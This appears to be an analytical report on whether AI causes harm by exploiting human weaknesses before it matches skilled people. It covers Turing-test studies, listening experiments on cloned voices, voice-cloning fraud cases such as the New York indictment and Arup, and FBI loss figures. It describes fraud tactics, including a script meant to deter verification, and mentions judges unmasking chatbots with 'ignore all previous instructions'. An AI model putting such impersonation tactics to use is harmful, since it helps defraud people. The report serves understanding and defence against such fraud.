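# Do AI Harms Begin at Human Weak Points? Forecasting Thresholds from Voice Cloning, Phishing and Persuasion

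## The claim that AI harm begins at human weak points

People who forecast harm from artificial intelligence (AI) usually compare AI systems with capable humans. On this view, serious danger starts when a system can do what a skilled professional does. Several AI companies have written a version of this idea into their safety policies as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

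A rival claim is that the danger starts earlier. People have predictable limits of perception, judgement and attachment. They mistake one voice for another, act in haste when frightened, and grow fond of things that answer back. An AI system that can exploit such a weakness may not need to be good at much else. It could pass the harm threshold while remaining far below skilled people at most work. The harm threshold is the point at which a system's abilities, in the conditions of its use, begin to cause serious harm.

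### Harris's claim and Altman's prediction

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist then at the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation, made this claim to a technology-industry audience on 23 April 2019. Harris argued in *Humane* that everyone had been watching for the day when machines would overtake human strengths and take people's jobs, but "there's this much earlier moment when technology actually overwhelms human weaknesses". He thought that moment had already passed, and he traced many problems to it, from addiction to political polarisation. Axios, in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019), applied the point to AI in particular, reporting that the systems might not match humans at their best but had become very good at exploiting human weaknesses.

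Harris explained the reasoning in testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee later that year. He had learned as a child magician that he did not have to be cleverer than the astrophysicist in the front row, because "you just have to know their weaknesses".

Harris took most of his examples from social media. He said YouTube's recommendation software builds a model of each viewer from past clicks, then tests videos on the model to find the one that will keep the viewer watching longest. He cited counts in which 20% of Google's search results about a flat earth favoured the idea, compared with 35% of YouTube's search results and 90% of its recommendations. These counts cover what the software showed people, and nobody can tell from them how many viewers changed their minds. He also showed a graph of depressive symptoms among women and girls that climbed after about 2013, as social media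 spread. That rise could have other causes. To separate them, a researcher needs to measure the effect against a control group, whose members get a neutral or ordinary treatment. Harris had no control group, and he told his audience that the problem was too urgent to wait for more research.

In the YouTube example, Harris compared the viewer to someone playing chess against an opponent who sees many more moves ahead. But software that predicts a person's choices that well is strong, perhaps superhuman, at one narrow task. So Harris was already mixing two situations, one in which people are easy to influence and one in which the machine is unusually good at influencing them.

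Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related prediction in a post on 24 October 2023. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and press coverage included Lee (2023), *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. In a 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

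In their predictions, Harris compared AI with the person it tries to persuade, while Altman compared it with other persuaders. Altman's standard is much higher, since many mediocre con artists meet Harris's every day.

### Three comparisons

A scammer phones a bank's customer, pretends to work for the bank and asks the customer to move money into a "safe" account. Suppose an AI system makes the call instead.

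An AI system can be compared with the *target's defences*, the ability of the person on the receiving end to detect, check or resist. In a fraudulent phone call, the customer might notice something odd, or hang up and ring the bank. The system can also be compared with the *attacker's skill*, meaning how well a skilled human, here a practised telephone fraudster, does the same manipulative or persuasive task. The third comparison is with *general competence*, human-level ability across most intellectual work. The phone call hardly matters to this comparison, which depends on whether the same system could also audit the bank's books or draft its contracts.

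Defences vary from person to person, and in the same person from hour to hour, so there is no single day on which a system gets past them. A clumsy email that one reader in ten thousand believes has beaten that reader's defences. By that standard, the slot machine, which Harris used as a comparison, overwhelmed human weaknesses without any intelligence, and his "much earlier moment" would date to the nineteenth century. Whether a system can beat somebody's defences is therefore a poor basis for forecasting. How many people it beats, and how badly it harms them, matters much more.

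An AI system that performs as well as an expert fraudster has reached human-level skill at one task, so the harm it does also fits the view that harm begins when machines match skilled humans. The claim that harm begins at human weak points therefore holds only if systems pass both the target's defences and the attacker's skill well before they reach general competence. If a system reached all three points within a few months, knowing about human weakness would barely change a forecast.

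There are decent arguments both for and against expecting a wide gap. A persuader needs only words or a voice, and never has to build anything that works in the physical world. The persuader can also fail with most people and still succeed with some. But good persuasion draws on general abilities such as knowing the facts, following what the other person means and planning several steps ahead. If those abilities improve together, skill at persuasion may rise along with everything else.

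Altman's prediction could come true without supporting the claim that harm comes before general competence. He compared superhuman persuasion with *superhuman* general intelligence, which is a higher bar than general competence. For example, AI could reach human level across most intellectual work, become a superhuman persuader a year later, and exceed people at everything a few years after that.

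### Conversation as a first illustration

Machines with little ability have long done well against people in conversation. The record starts with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in *ELIZA* (1966). The program ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and searched each sentence a user typed for keywords. Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for putting a reply together. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the text between them and put it into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you". The keyword "everybody" ranked above "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind, so the program could ask who it was. The largest dictionary he had tried held about 50 keywords.

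Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a long boat ride can answer "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant. The patient assumes that the remark has a purpose. In the discussion at the end of *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker makes this assumption and then credits the other party with knowledge and insight that the speaker has supplied.

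People still responded strongly. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce a later passage in which he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room.

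These stories are anecdotes. Weizenbaum did not report how many users reacted this way, and he had no control group, such as people typing their troubles into a machine that did not answer. Nobody in the stories comes to harm, either. But they do show that a program with almost no ability can draw an emotional response, even from someone who knows how it works.

Fooling people who are actively trying to spot the machine is harder. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, now called the Turing test, to see whether a machine could do it. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the version in which a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then tries to pick the human. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The machines included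 a copy of ELIZA and several large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it.

Some of the models received instructions to play a persona: an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With that persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so judges picked it over the real human nearly three times in four. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% with the same persona. Without it GPT-4.5 managed only 36%, a drop of 37 percentage points. (A percentage point, or pp, is the unit of difference between two percentages; researchers also use it for movement on an attitude scale from 0 to 100. In relative terms the same drop is about half.)

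Judges picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time. It was included as a check, because a score near 50% might have meant only that judges were guessing at random. ELIZA's low score showed that they could spot a weak program. More surprisingly, without the persona neither GPT-4.5 nor the older GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA.

The judges went wrong mostly because they made small talk and relied on style. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried these tactics. Knowing more about language models, or using chatbots often, made no consistent difference to their accuracy.

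*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes this kind of test as too easy. It argues that earlier experiments, including one by Jones and Bergen, used a very simple version of the game in which humans do not perform well. It adds that a machine should never score above 50%, since nothing can be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a person, and a machine can fit that idea better than a given student does. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure intelligence.

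For a question about human weakness, though, a game that people play badly is just what a researcher wants.

The game measures only the target's defences. The human partners were being themselves, so nobody compared the models with a skilled impostor. The judges had an advantage over people in ordinary life, because they knew that one partner was a machine and could compare the two side by side. But they also had nothing to lose from a wrong answer and no way to check their answers.

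Later tests mostly agree. Jones and Bergen repeated theirs with 15-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 won 59%, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better, since models are trained on far less Finnish than English. Over 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small enough that judges with a true accuracy of 60% could easily have produced this result. Judges who relied on colloquial language and other stylistic cues were wrong more often than right, which is more informative than the overall score. ChatGPT 5.2 had also written its own role instructions, whereas GPT-4.5 had needed a persona written by researchers.

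People do better in other test designs. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an online game in which over 1.5 million players each chatted with a single partner for two minutes, and those who faced a bot identified it 60% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) bases the finding in its title on 72,191 tests across six language and vision tasks.

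### From ability to harm

Passing for human does no damage by itself. A human fraudster passes for human already, so a chatbot that does the same need not fool a larger share of its targets. It can take over the typing, however, and then the number of conversations no longer depends on how many people a gang can hire. A simple product keeps these effects apart:

harm = attempts × share that reach someone × share of those that succeed × loss per success

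A hypothetical gang sends fraudulent messages by hand, then switches to an AI system that writes no more convincingly than the gang did. The system writes faster, and because it varies the wording, spam filters catch fewer messages.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per month | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that reach a reader | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those readers who pay | 1% | 1% |
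| Loss per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Victims | 20 | 200 |
| Total loss | $40,000 | $400,000 |

Harm rises tenfold although the success rate stays at 1%. Uplift is how much better, cheaper or faster someone does a harmful task with AI than without it. The gang has gained a great deal of uplift, and none of it came from better persuasion. Even if the AI messages were half as convincing as the human attacker's, with a success rate of 0.5%, the total loss would be $200,000, five times the original.

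Losses can also fall when messages become more persuasive. Suppose the AI messages persuade 2% of readers, twice the previous share, but the gang still sends 10,000 and a better filter lets only 5% through. Then 500 people read them, 10 pay, and the loss falls to $20,000. An experimenter who measured only the success rate would have reported that the danger had doubled.

The target's defences and the attacker's skill both mainly affect the share of attempts that succeed. General competence is not one of the four terms, but a more capable system might raise any of them, for instance by picking richer victims.

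The factors also depend on one another. A large volume of messages may prompt banks and email providers to tighten their checks, and the most gullible readers may be deceived first, so the next 10,000 messages bring in less money than the last. The formula fits fraud best, where attempts are separate and losses are in dollars. It fits poorly when a lonely person talks to the same chatbot every evening, because the loss may build up over months without any single moment at which an attempt succeeds. Exposure is a better guide in such cases, meaning how many people a system reaches, how often and for how long.

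## Listening tests of cloned voices

Voice cloning is a good test of the claim that harm begins at human weak points because the software has almost no general competence. It turns text into speech that sounds like a particular person, but it cannot plan a fraud or decide whom to call. If people still cannot tell a cloned voice from the real one, this narrow ability is enough to get past one of the target's defences.

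### How cloning works

Cloning software has two main parts, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains. An encoder reduces a recording of someone's voice to a compact description of how that person sounds. A decoder then produces new speech that fits the description, from either typed text or a recording of somebody else talking.

Voice cloning software used to need a lot of recorded speech. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) used a model that had learned its English voice from a woman reading passages from seven books. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) made each clone from about four minutes of speech, and *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) needed only two recorded responses per speaker. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake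 a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a claim by the security company McAfee that three seconds of audio gave it an "85% match" to the original. That kind of score measures how alike two recordings are, so it doesn't show how many listeners would be fooled.

Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gathered at least an hour of recordings for each newsreader they cloned in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* A rough copy needs far less, and anyone who has posted a few videos has probably published enough. Permission is not much of an obstacle either. Arshad writes that Consumer Reports tried six cloning products in 2025, and four of them only required users to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice.

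### What listeners can hear

Mai and colleagues recruited 529 people online, roughly half to listen in English and half in Mandarin. About half of the listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real. They were right 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They caught 73% of the fakes but called 32% of the real clips fake.

The other listeners heard the same sentence twice, once from the woman and once from the software, and picked out the fake 86% of the time. That task is much easier than judging a phone call, where there is no genuine version for comparison. The experiment had only one speaker in each language, so the results may reflect those two voices more than synthetic speech generally.

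Barrington and colleagues fixed that problem by cloning 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose software had produced a fake phone message from President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. In the first task, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not mention AI. The typical listener said "same" every time when both clips came from one real person, and 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was that person's clone. The paper's headline figure of about 80% comes from the second result.

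The researchers also paired real people whose voices software had rated as similar. The typical listener said "same" for only 11% of these pairs. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring the attacker's skill. A good impressionist would presumably beat 11%, but the researchers did not test one. Still, a stranger with cheap software can pass for someone far more easily than a stranger who happens to sound similar.

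In the second task, another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Recognising the speaker and believing the speech is real are separate judgements. Someone might well think "that's my brother's voice" and also notice that it sounds like a machine. A fraudster who imitates a relative needs the listener to be wrong about both who is speaking and whether the speech is real.

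Lavan and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London got a more worrying result. Their 50 listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones of the same people, and judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human.

### Measuring sensitivity with d-prime

Percentages like these mix up two things: how well people hear a difference and how suspicious they are. A listener who calls every clip human gets all the real voices right and all the clones wrong without hearing anything useful. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d-prime:

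d-prime = z(share of real voices judged human) − z(share of clones judged human)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For the London experiment:

z(0.62) − z(0.58) = 0.305 − 0.202 ≈ 0.10

Guessing gives a d-prime of 0, because a guesser labels clones "human" as often as real voices. If half the clips are real and the listener favors neither answer, a d-prime of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers and a d-prime of 0.10 to 52%.

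When Lavan and colleagues averaged each listener's d-prime, they also got 0.10, too close to 0 to rule out guessing. In their second experiment, with 50 listeners and a wider mix of voices, the average was 0.13. This was statistically different from 0 but still tiny, so listeners may hear something, but it would hardly help them on the phone.

This result applies only to clones. The same team also tested generic AI voices, which ElevenLabs generated without copying a particular person. Listeners judged only 41% of those to be human, compared with 81% of the real voices, and their d-prime for telling the two apart was 1.30. So Queen Mary University of London's headline, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is too broad.

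### "Indistinguishable" and "more real than real"

The London team was looking for a stronger effect, called hyperrealism. In some earlier experiments, people had judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. The team found no such effect for voices overall.

D-prime is 0 when clones are indistinguishable from real voices, so that listeners call both human equally often. It is negative when clones are hyperreal, meaning that listeners call them human more often than real voices. Listeners with a negative d-prime can hear a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing all their answers would identify clones better than chance, which would not work at a d-prime of 0. An indistinguishable voice is enough for a fraudster, so a lack of hyperrealism offers little reassurance.

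Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, wrote that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". The London results fit that claim, but Barrington and colleagues' listeners did noticeably better with clones made using the same company's software. One likely reason is that the London team removed breaths, silences and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings. Barrington's listeners often mentioned listening for breathing and background noise. Listeners' judgments also depend on the other clips they hear. The London listeners who heard clones accepted 62% of the real voices as real, while those who heard generic AI voices accepted 81% of the same recordings.

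A much larger experiment suggests that people are getting worse at hearing fakes but can still do it to some extent. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about real speech and the output of 138 systems. Müller and others had run the same game in 2021 with 13 older systems. The table gives d-prime calculated from the overall percentages in each experiment.

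| Experiment | Real voices judged human | Fake voices judged human | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game, reported by Müller and Choong | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 68% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64% | 39% | 0.6 |

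Players were worse at telling real speech from fake in the second game than in the first, with d-prime falling from 1.2 to 0.9. Part of the fall may come from the recordings, since the two games used different ones. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing fakes than in 2021 and have simply become more distrustful of real speech. Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because more suspicious listeners would catch more fakes as well as reject more real clips, and players in the second game caught slightly fewer fakes.

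*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a similar pooled average from earlier research. An analysis of 56 papers put accuracy for fake audio at 62%, though only eight of the results it combined were about audio.

### Familiar voices and real telephone calls

Nearly all these listeners heard strangers' voices. Evidence is thin and contradictory on whether people detect clones better when they know the voice well, as a parent would when a scammer imitates their daughter.

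López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned interviews with Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. The listeners scored 77% on voices they knew and 74% on voices they did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and about 50% for unfamiliar ones. By contrast, Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recognised the clone of a university professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

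CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family* reports a preliminary result from Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University. Among 120 listeners, accuracy on AI-generated samples was 63% for Donald Trump and about 73% for Linus Sebastian, a celebrity with a smaller following. With only two speakers, the difference may be due to one clone being better than the other. One listener thought the speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that it must be the real Trump. People who know a speaker can judge by more than sound, but a fraudster can supply those other cues too, such as the right nickname or a plausible crisis.

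People do seem to notice a difference when a friend's voice is cloned. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of themselves and of a friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Those who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about equally trustworthy, while the strangers tended to rate the clones higher. These were ratings of character, however, and a faint sense that a friend sounds off is much weaker than the suspicion that would make someone hang up.

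*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the experiment most like a real scam. The researchers cloned the voices of some participants from seven pairs of relatives or friends and placed test calls that appeared to come from a trusted number. In interviews, the participants described the familiar voice as highly persuasive, above all in a family emergency. This supports the idea that a cloned voice can fool people who know the speaker, but 14 people are too few to estimate a success rate. The study also had no control group that received the same request from an unfamiliar voice, so the trusted number may explain much of the effect.

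It is also uncertain how telephone sound affects listeners' judgments. *RVCBench* (2026) put cloned speech through compression and a simulated narrow-band phone line, and found that both removed acoustic detail and made the speech less intelligible. These measurements came from software, not listeners. A bad line may make a clone more convincing by hiding its faults, or less convincing by making it sound less like the person. Listeners can also blame the line for anything strange, because real callers sound worse on a bad line too.

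Conversation might help listeners detect a cloned voice. In Barrington and colleagues' second task, people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. The Spanish results fit this advice, since listeners scored 75% on interviews in Spanish and 58% on audiobooks. But participants only listened to clips and didn't talk with the speaker, and a frightened parent may not want to make conversation.

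### Warnings, distraction and language

In most of these experiments, participants knew that some clips were fake and had nothing to do but listen. Barrington and colleagues expect people in ordinary life to pay less attention and be fooled more often. This is plausible, but tests of it have had mixed results.

Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. The task did not reduce accuracy overall. The listeners did better when they watched related news footage instead, though neither distraction resembles panic.

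In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) told some of their 47 listeners that the audio came from a promising new technology, and others that a malicious group was attacking the platform. The wording had no overall effect on accuracy, but all 47 had instructions to mark anything that sounded artificial, so even the reassured listeners were on the alert. The paper also reports worse-than-chance detection of fully synthetic speech. This result is less striking than it sounds, because listeners had to mark the suspicious stretches of each clip, and someone who correctly thought a whole clip was fake but marked only one moment would have scored badly.

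In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of scam calls, half in human voices and half in generic AI voices. Average accuracy was 37.5%, well below guessing. This is inconsistent with the paper's reported d-prime of about 0, which should produce about 50% accuracy with equal numbers of human and AI clips. The human clips also came from just two speakers, so an unusual performance by either could have lowered the score. The listeners' explanations are more useful than the score. They said they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written "ums" into the scripts for both kinds of voice.

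Practice helps listeners only a little. Mai and colleagues played five fakes to half their listeners before the test and saw only a slight improvement. Players in Müller and Choong's game learned the right answer after every clip, yet accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15. Some of that rise may have come from weaker players quitting. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not help them tell which voices were real.

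Most of the research is in English. Mai and colleagues found no difference between English and Mandarin, but their listeners were fluent in the language they heard. People do worse in a foreign language. In a study by López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish listeners scored 66% on Spanish clips and 55% on Japanese ones. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, added 26 Japanese listeners and again found that people did better in their own language. Overall accuracy was 59%. The language gap matters for migrants and for anyone who does business in a second language.

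### Automatic detectors

Software detects cloned voices better than people do. In Müller and Choong's game, a detector classified 94.5% of the clips correctly, compared with 68.7% for the human players. Its accuracy was lower on clips from some newer kinds of system, falling to 84% for those that generate speech piece by piece, as a chatbot generates text. Detectors generally do worse on cloning software that was not in their training data, and new cloning software keeps appearing. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* calls reliable detection "largely unresolved", even though forensic experts at least have time to examine a recording.

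Even 94.5% accuracy would be too low for screening ordinary calls. Suppose a phone company checks 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice, and its detector is right 94.5% of the time on both real and cloned voices. It would catch about 95 of the clones but also flag about 5,500 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Fewer than 2% of the warnings would be correct, and customers would soon learn to ignore them.

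Barrington and colleagues also point out that most detectors analyse a finished recording, while a fraud victim needs an answer during the call, and that software that listens to every call seriously intrudes on privacy. (Farid, one of the three, co-founded a company that develops detection technology.) They also consider inaudible watermarks, which the makers of cloning software could add to everything it produces. Watermarks would help if every maker used them, but otherwise scammers would move to a service that didn't.

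### Calling back and code words

People can protect themselves by checking something other than the sound, even if they get no better at recognizing cloned voices. Cloning a daughter's voice doesn't give a fraudster her phone or anything she knows.

A woman who gets a call in her daughter's voice can check it by hanging up and dialing her daughter's usual number. That call goes to the daughter's phone, however good the imitation was. The number shown on an incoming call can't replace this check, because callers can fake it. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes fraudulent test calls to 3,000 unsuspecting people at a university. A false caller ID significantly increased the chance that they would give away their Social Security numbers.

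A code word works in a similar way. The family agrees on it in advance and keeps it off the internet, so a fraudster cannot get it from recordings in which nobody says it. A question about family history is a weaker check, since the answer may be on social media. In the harm formula, the share of attempts that succeed can stay close to 0 even when d-prime is close to 0, provided that people make the check.

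People often don't phone the supposed victim to check. Arshad describes a Californian mother who heard crying on the phone and took it for her kidnapped daughter. She followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired money to Mexico before she rang her daughter, who had been at work all day. Calling her daughter at the start would have exposed the fraud, but the caller had told the mother not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and insisted that she leave the house at once, which made it hard for her to check with anyone else.

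Some families have already adopted these checks. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and partially sighted people prove their identity, said that her family had agreed on code words after fake emergency calls reached older people she knew. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports discussions with 37 people aged 70 to 94, many of whom already rang relatives to confirm suspicious messages or had a family code word. Some said that calling back does not help if the relative does not answer. Both studies describe what people do or intend to do when calm, and neither measured how often people remember to ask for the code word when a familiar voice sounds distressed.

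## Impersonation fraud and what the loss figures show

Fraudsters get money out of companies, even though companies should be harder to fool than a frightened parent. Staff can call the boss on a number they already have, and several people may handle a large payment before it leaves the bank. Prosecutors in New York have described how one group allegedly used AI to defraud companies.

### The New York indictment

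On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men of taking more than $129 million from companies by posing as chief executives and outside lawyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested two of them in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. The charges are unproven, and the account below is the prosecutors'.

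The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The group approached thousands of companies, often through the accounting department. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes one approach from the indictment. On 8 October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received a request, apparently from the chief executive, for help with a confidential deal. It came through an electronic signature service and included a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call.

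After a message like this, the group tried to get the employee on a phone or video call, where it used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive referred the employee to the lawyer, another impostor, who eventually said where to send the money.

The New York employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. The following month, the same approach allegedly cost a Rhode Island bank about $2.68 million.

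### Which checks failed

Recognizing the chief executive's voice gave an employee little protection, since listeners often accept clones as real. The fraudsters had also supplied the lawyer, so calling the lawyer only looked like an independent check. Brinsa writes that they generally used the names of real attorneys at large firms, so anyone who looked up the name would probably find a real person. Few accountants know what an outside lawyer sounds like, so this part of the fraud hardly needed a cloned voice.

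The group had allegedly also prepared for the chance that a colleague would see through the story. One defendant, who is said to have played most of the British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The reason it gave for secrecy was that the company being bought was publicly listed. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had yet, which would make asking a colleague feel like disobeying the boss.

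The New York payment failed because someone other than the deceived employee could still hold it. The indictment gives no reason for the back office's intervention. Its staff may have had an advantage because they had not spent the afternoon talking to someone convincingly impersonating a chief executive.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article for security professionals, warns that because of voice cloning, companies can no longer rely on calling back a "known" number. That is true of a number taken from the suspicious email, but not of one from the company's own directory.

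### What the AI contributed

The Justice Department's announcement misleadingly calls the technology "super intelligence". The indictment itself refers to artificial intelligence, according to Brinsa, and Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the announcement names no specific product. As far as the public accounts show, the software copied voices and faces, while people wrote the script, played the lawyers and laundered the money. If the allegations are true, a narrow AI ability contributed to serious harm, but experienced criminals supplied most of the skill.

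The announcement gives losses for six companies, ranging from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and totaling $31.9 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. If the "thousands" of targets were only 2,000, about 1.2% of them paid, and the real share may be lower. The group could fail with almost every target and still make a fortune because each success brought in millions.

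It is much harder to say how many of those successes depended on AI, because fraudsters were impersonating bosses by email and telephone long before voice cloning was cheap. Measuring how much AI helped would require comparing this group with a similar one that used the same script and ordinary voices, which a single prosecution doesn't allow.

### The Arup case

The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, to a similar fraud in January 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.

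Early reports suggested a live meeting full of artificial colleagues. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported police as saying that the clerk was the only real person on the call and that the fraudsters had made the others from recordings of real online meetings. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported police as saying that other employees had also been told to attend. These accounts conflict unless the other employees never joined.

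China Daily (2024) reports that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so the employee had no real conversation with anyone. The fake chief financial officer gave instructions and ended the call in a hurry, and the fraudsters sent further orders by instant message. The Standard reports that they also used email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable.

This makes Arup stronger evidence than the New York case that a narrow ability can be enough. If the meeting was a recording, the software only had to look and sound right for a short time, without answering questions or reacting to the employee's doubts. The fraudsters also did not need to break into Arup's computers. The company told Dezeen, an architecture magazine, that none of its internal systems were compromised.

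The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the transfers with Arup's headquarters, about a week after he began sending money. Checking with headquarters before the first transfer would probably have saved the whole HK$200 million. The New York script allegedly discouraged this kind of check.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

Two spectacular cases are weak evidence of how common this kind of fraud is. The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It recorded 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, out of just over a million complaints of all kinds, with losses of $20.877 billion.

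AI-related complaints therefore made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses:

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million ≈ 4.3%

The shares differ by type of crime. Business email compromise, in the table below, covers frauds in which someone tricks a business into transferring money, usually by posing as an executive or supplier. The category includes fraud by telephone and video call as well as by email.

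| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

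Investment fraud accounted for about 70% of the AI-related losses. Scams that imitate a relative in distress, the kind people most associate with voice cloning, accounted for just over $5 million. Criminals may be using AI more to write messages than to copy voices. The FBI describes investment scammers using it to quickly generate thousands of different-looking conversations with targets. Many of these operations now rely on trafficked people as forced labour, and software could do much of their typing.

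People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of losses overall, so the figures are not evidence that AI fraud falls especially heavily on older people.

The breakdown by type is incomplete. Its rows add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, about $95 million less than the AI total. Even if all the missing money belonged to investment fraud, the AI share of investment fraud losses would rise only to 8.4%.

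### Why the count can be too low or too high

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it contains a reference to artificial intelligence. The label therefore depends mostly on what victims noticed and thought worth mentioning. A victim who never realizes the voice was fake has no reason to mention AI, so the most successful imitations are the least likely to be counted.

Better technology could even make recorded losses fall. Suppose criminals use AI to steal $1 billion, and victims recognise the AI in cases worth 40% of the money. Recorded AI losses are then $400 million. The next year, criminals steal $2 billion with better tools, but victims recognise the AI in cases worth only 15% of the money. Recorded losses fall by a quarter, to $300 million, although real losses have doubled.

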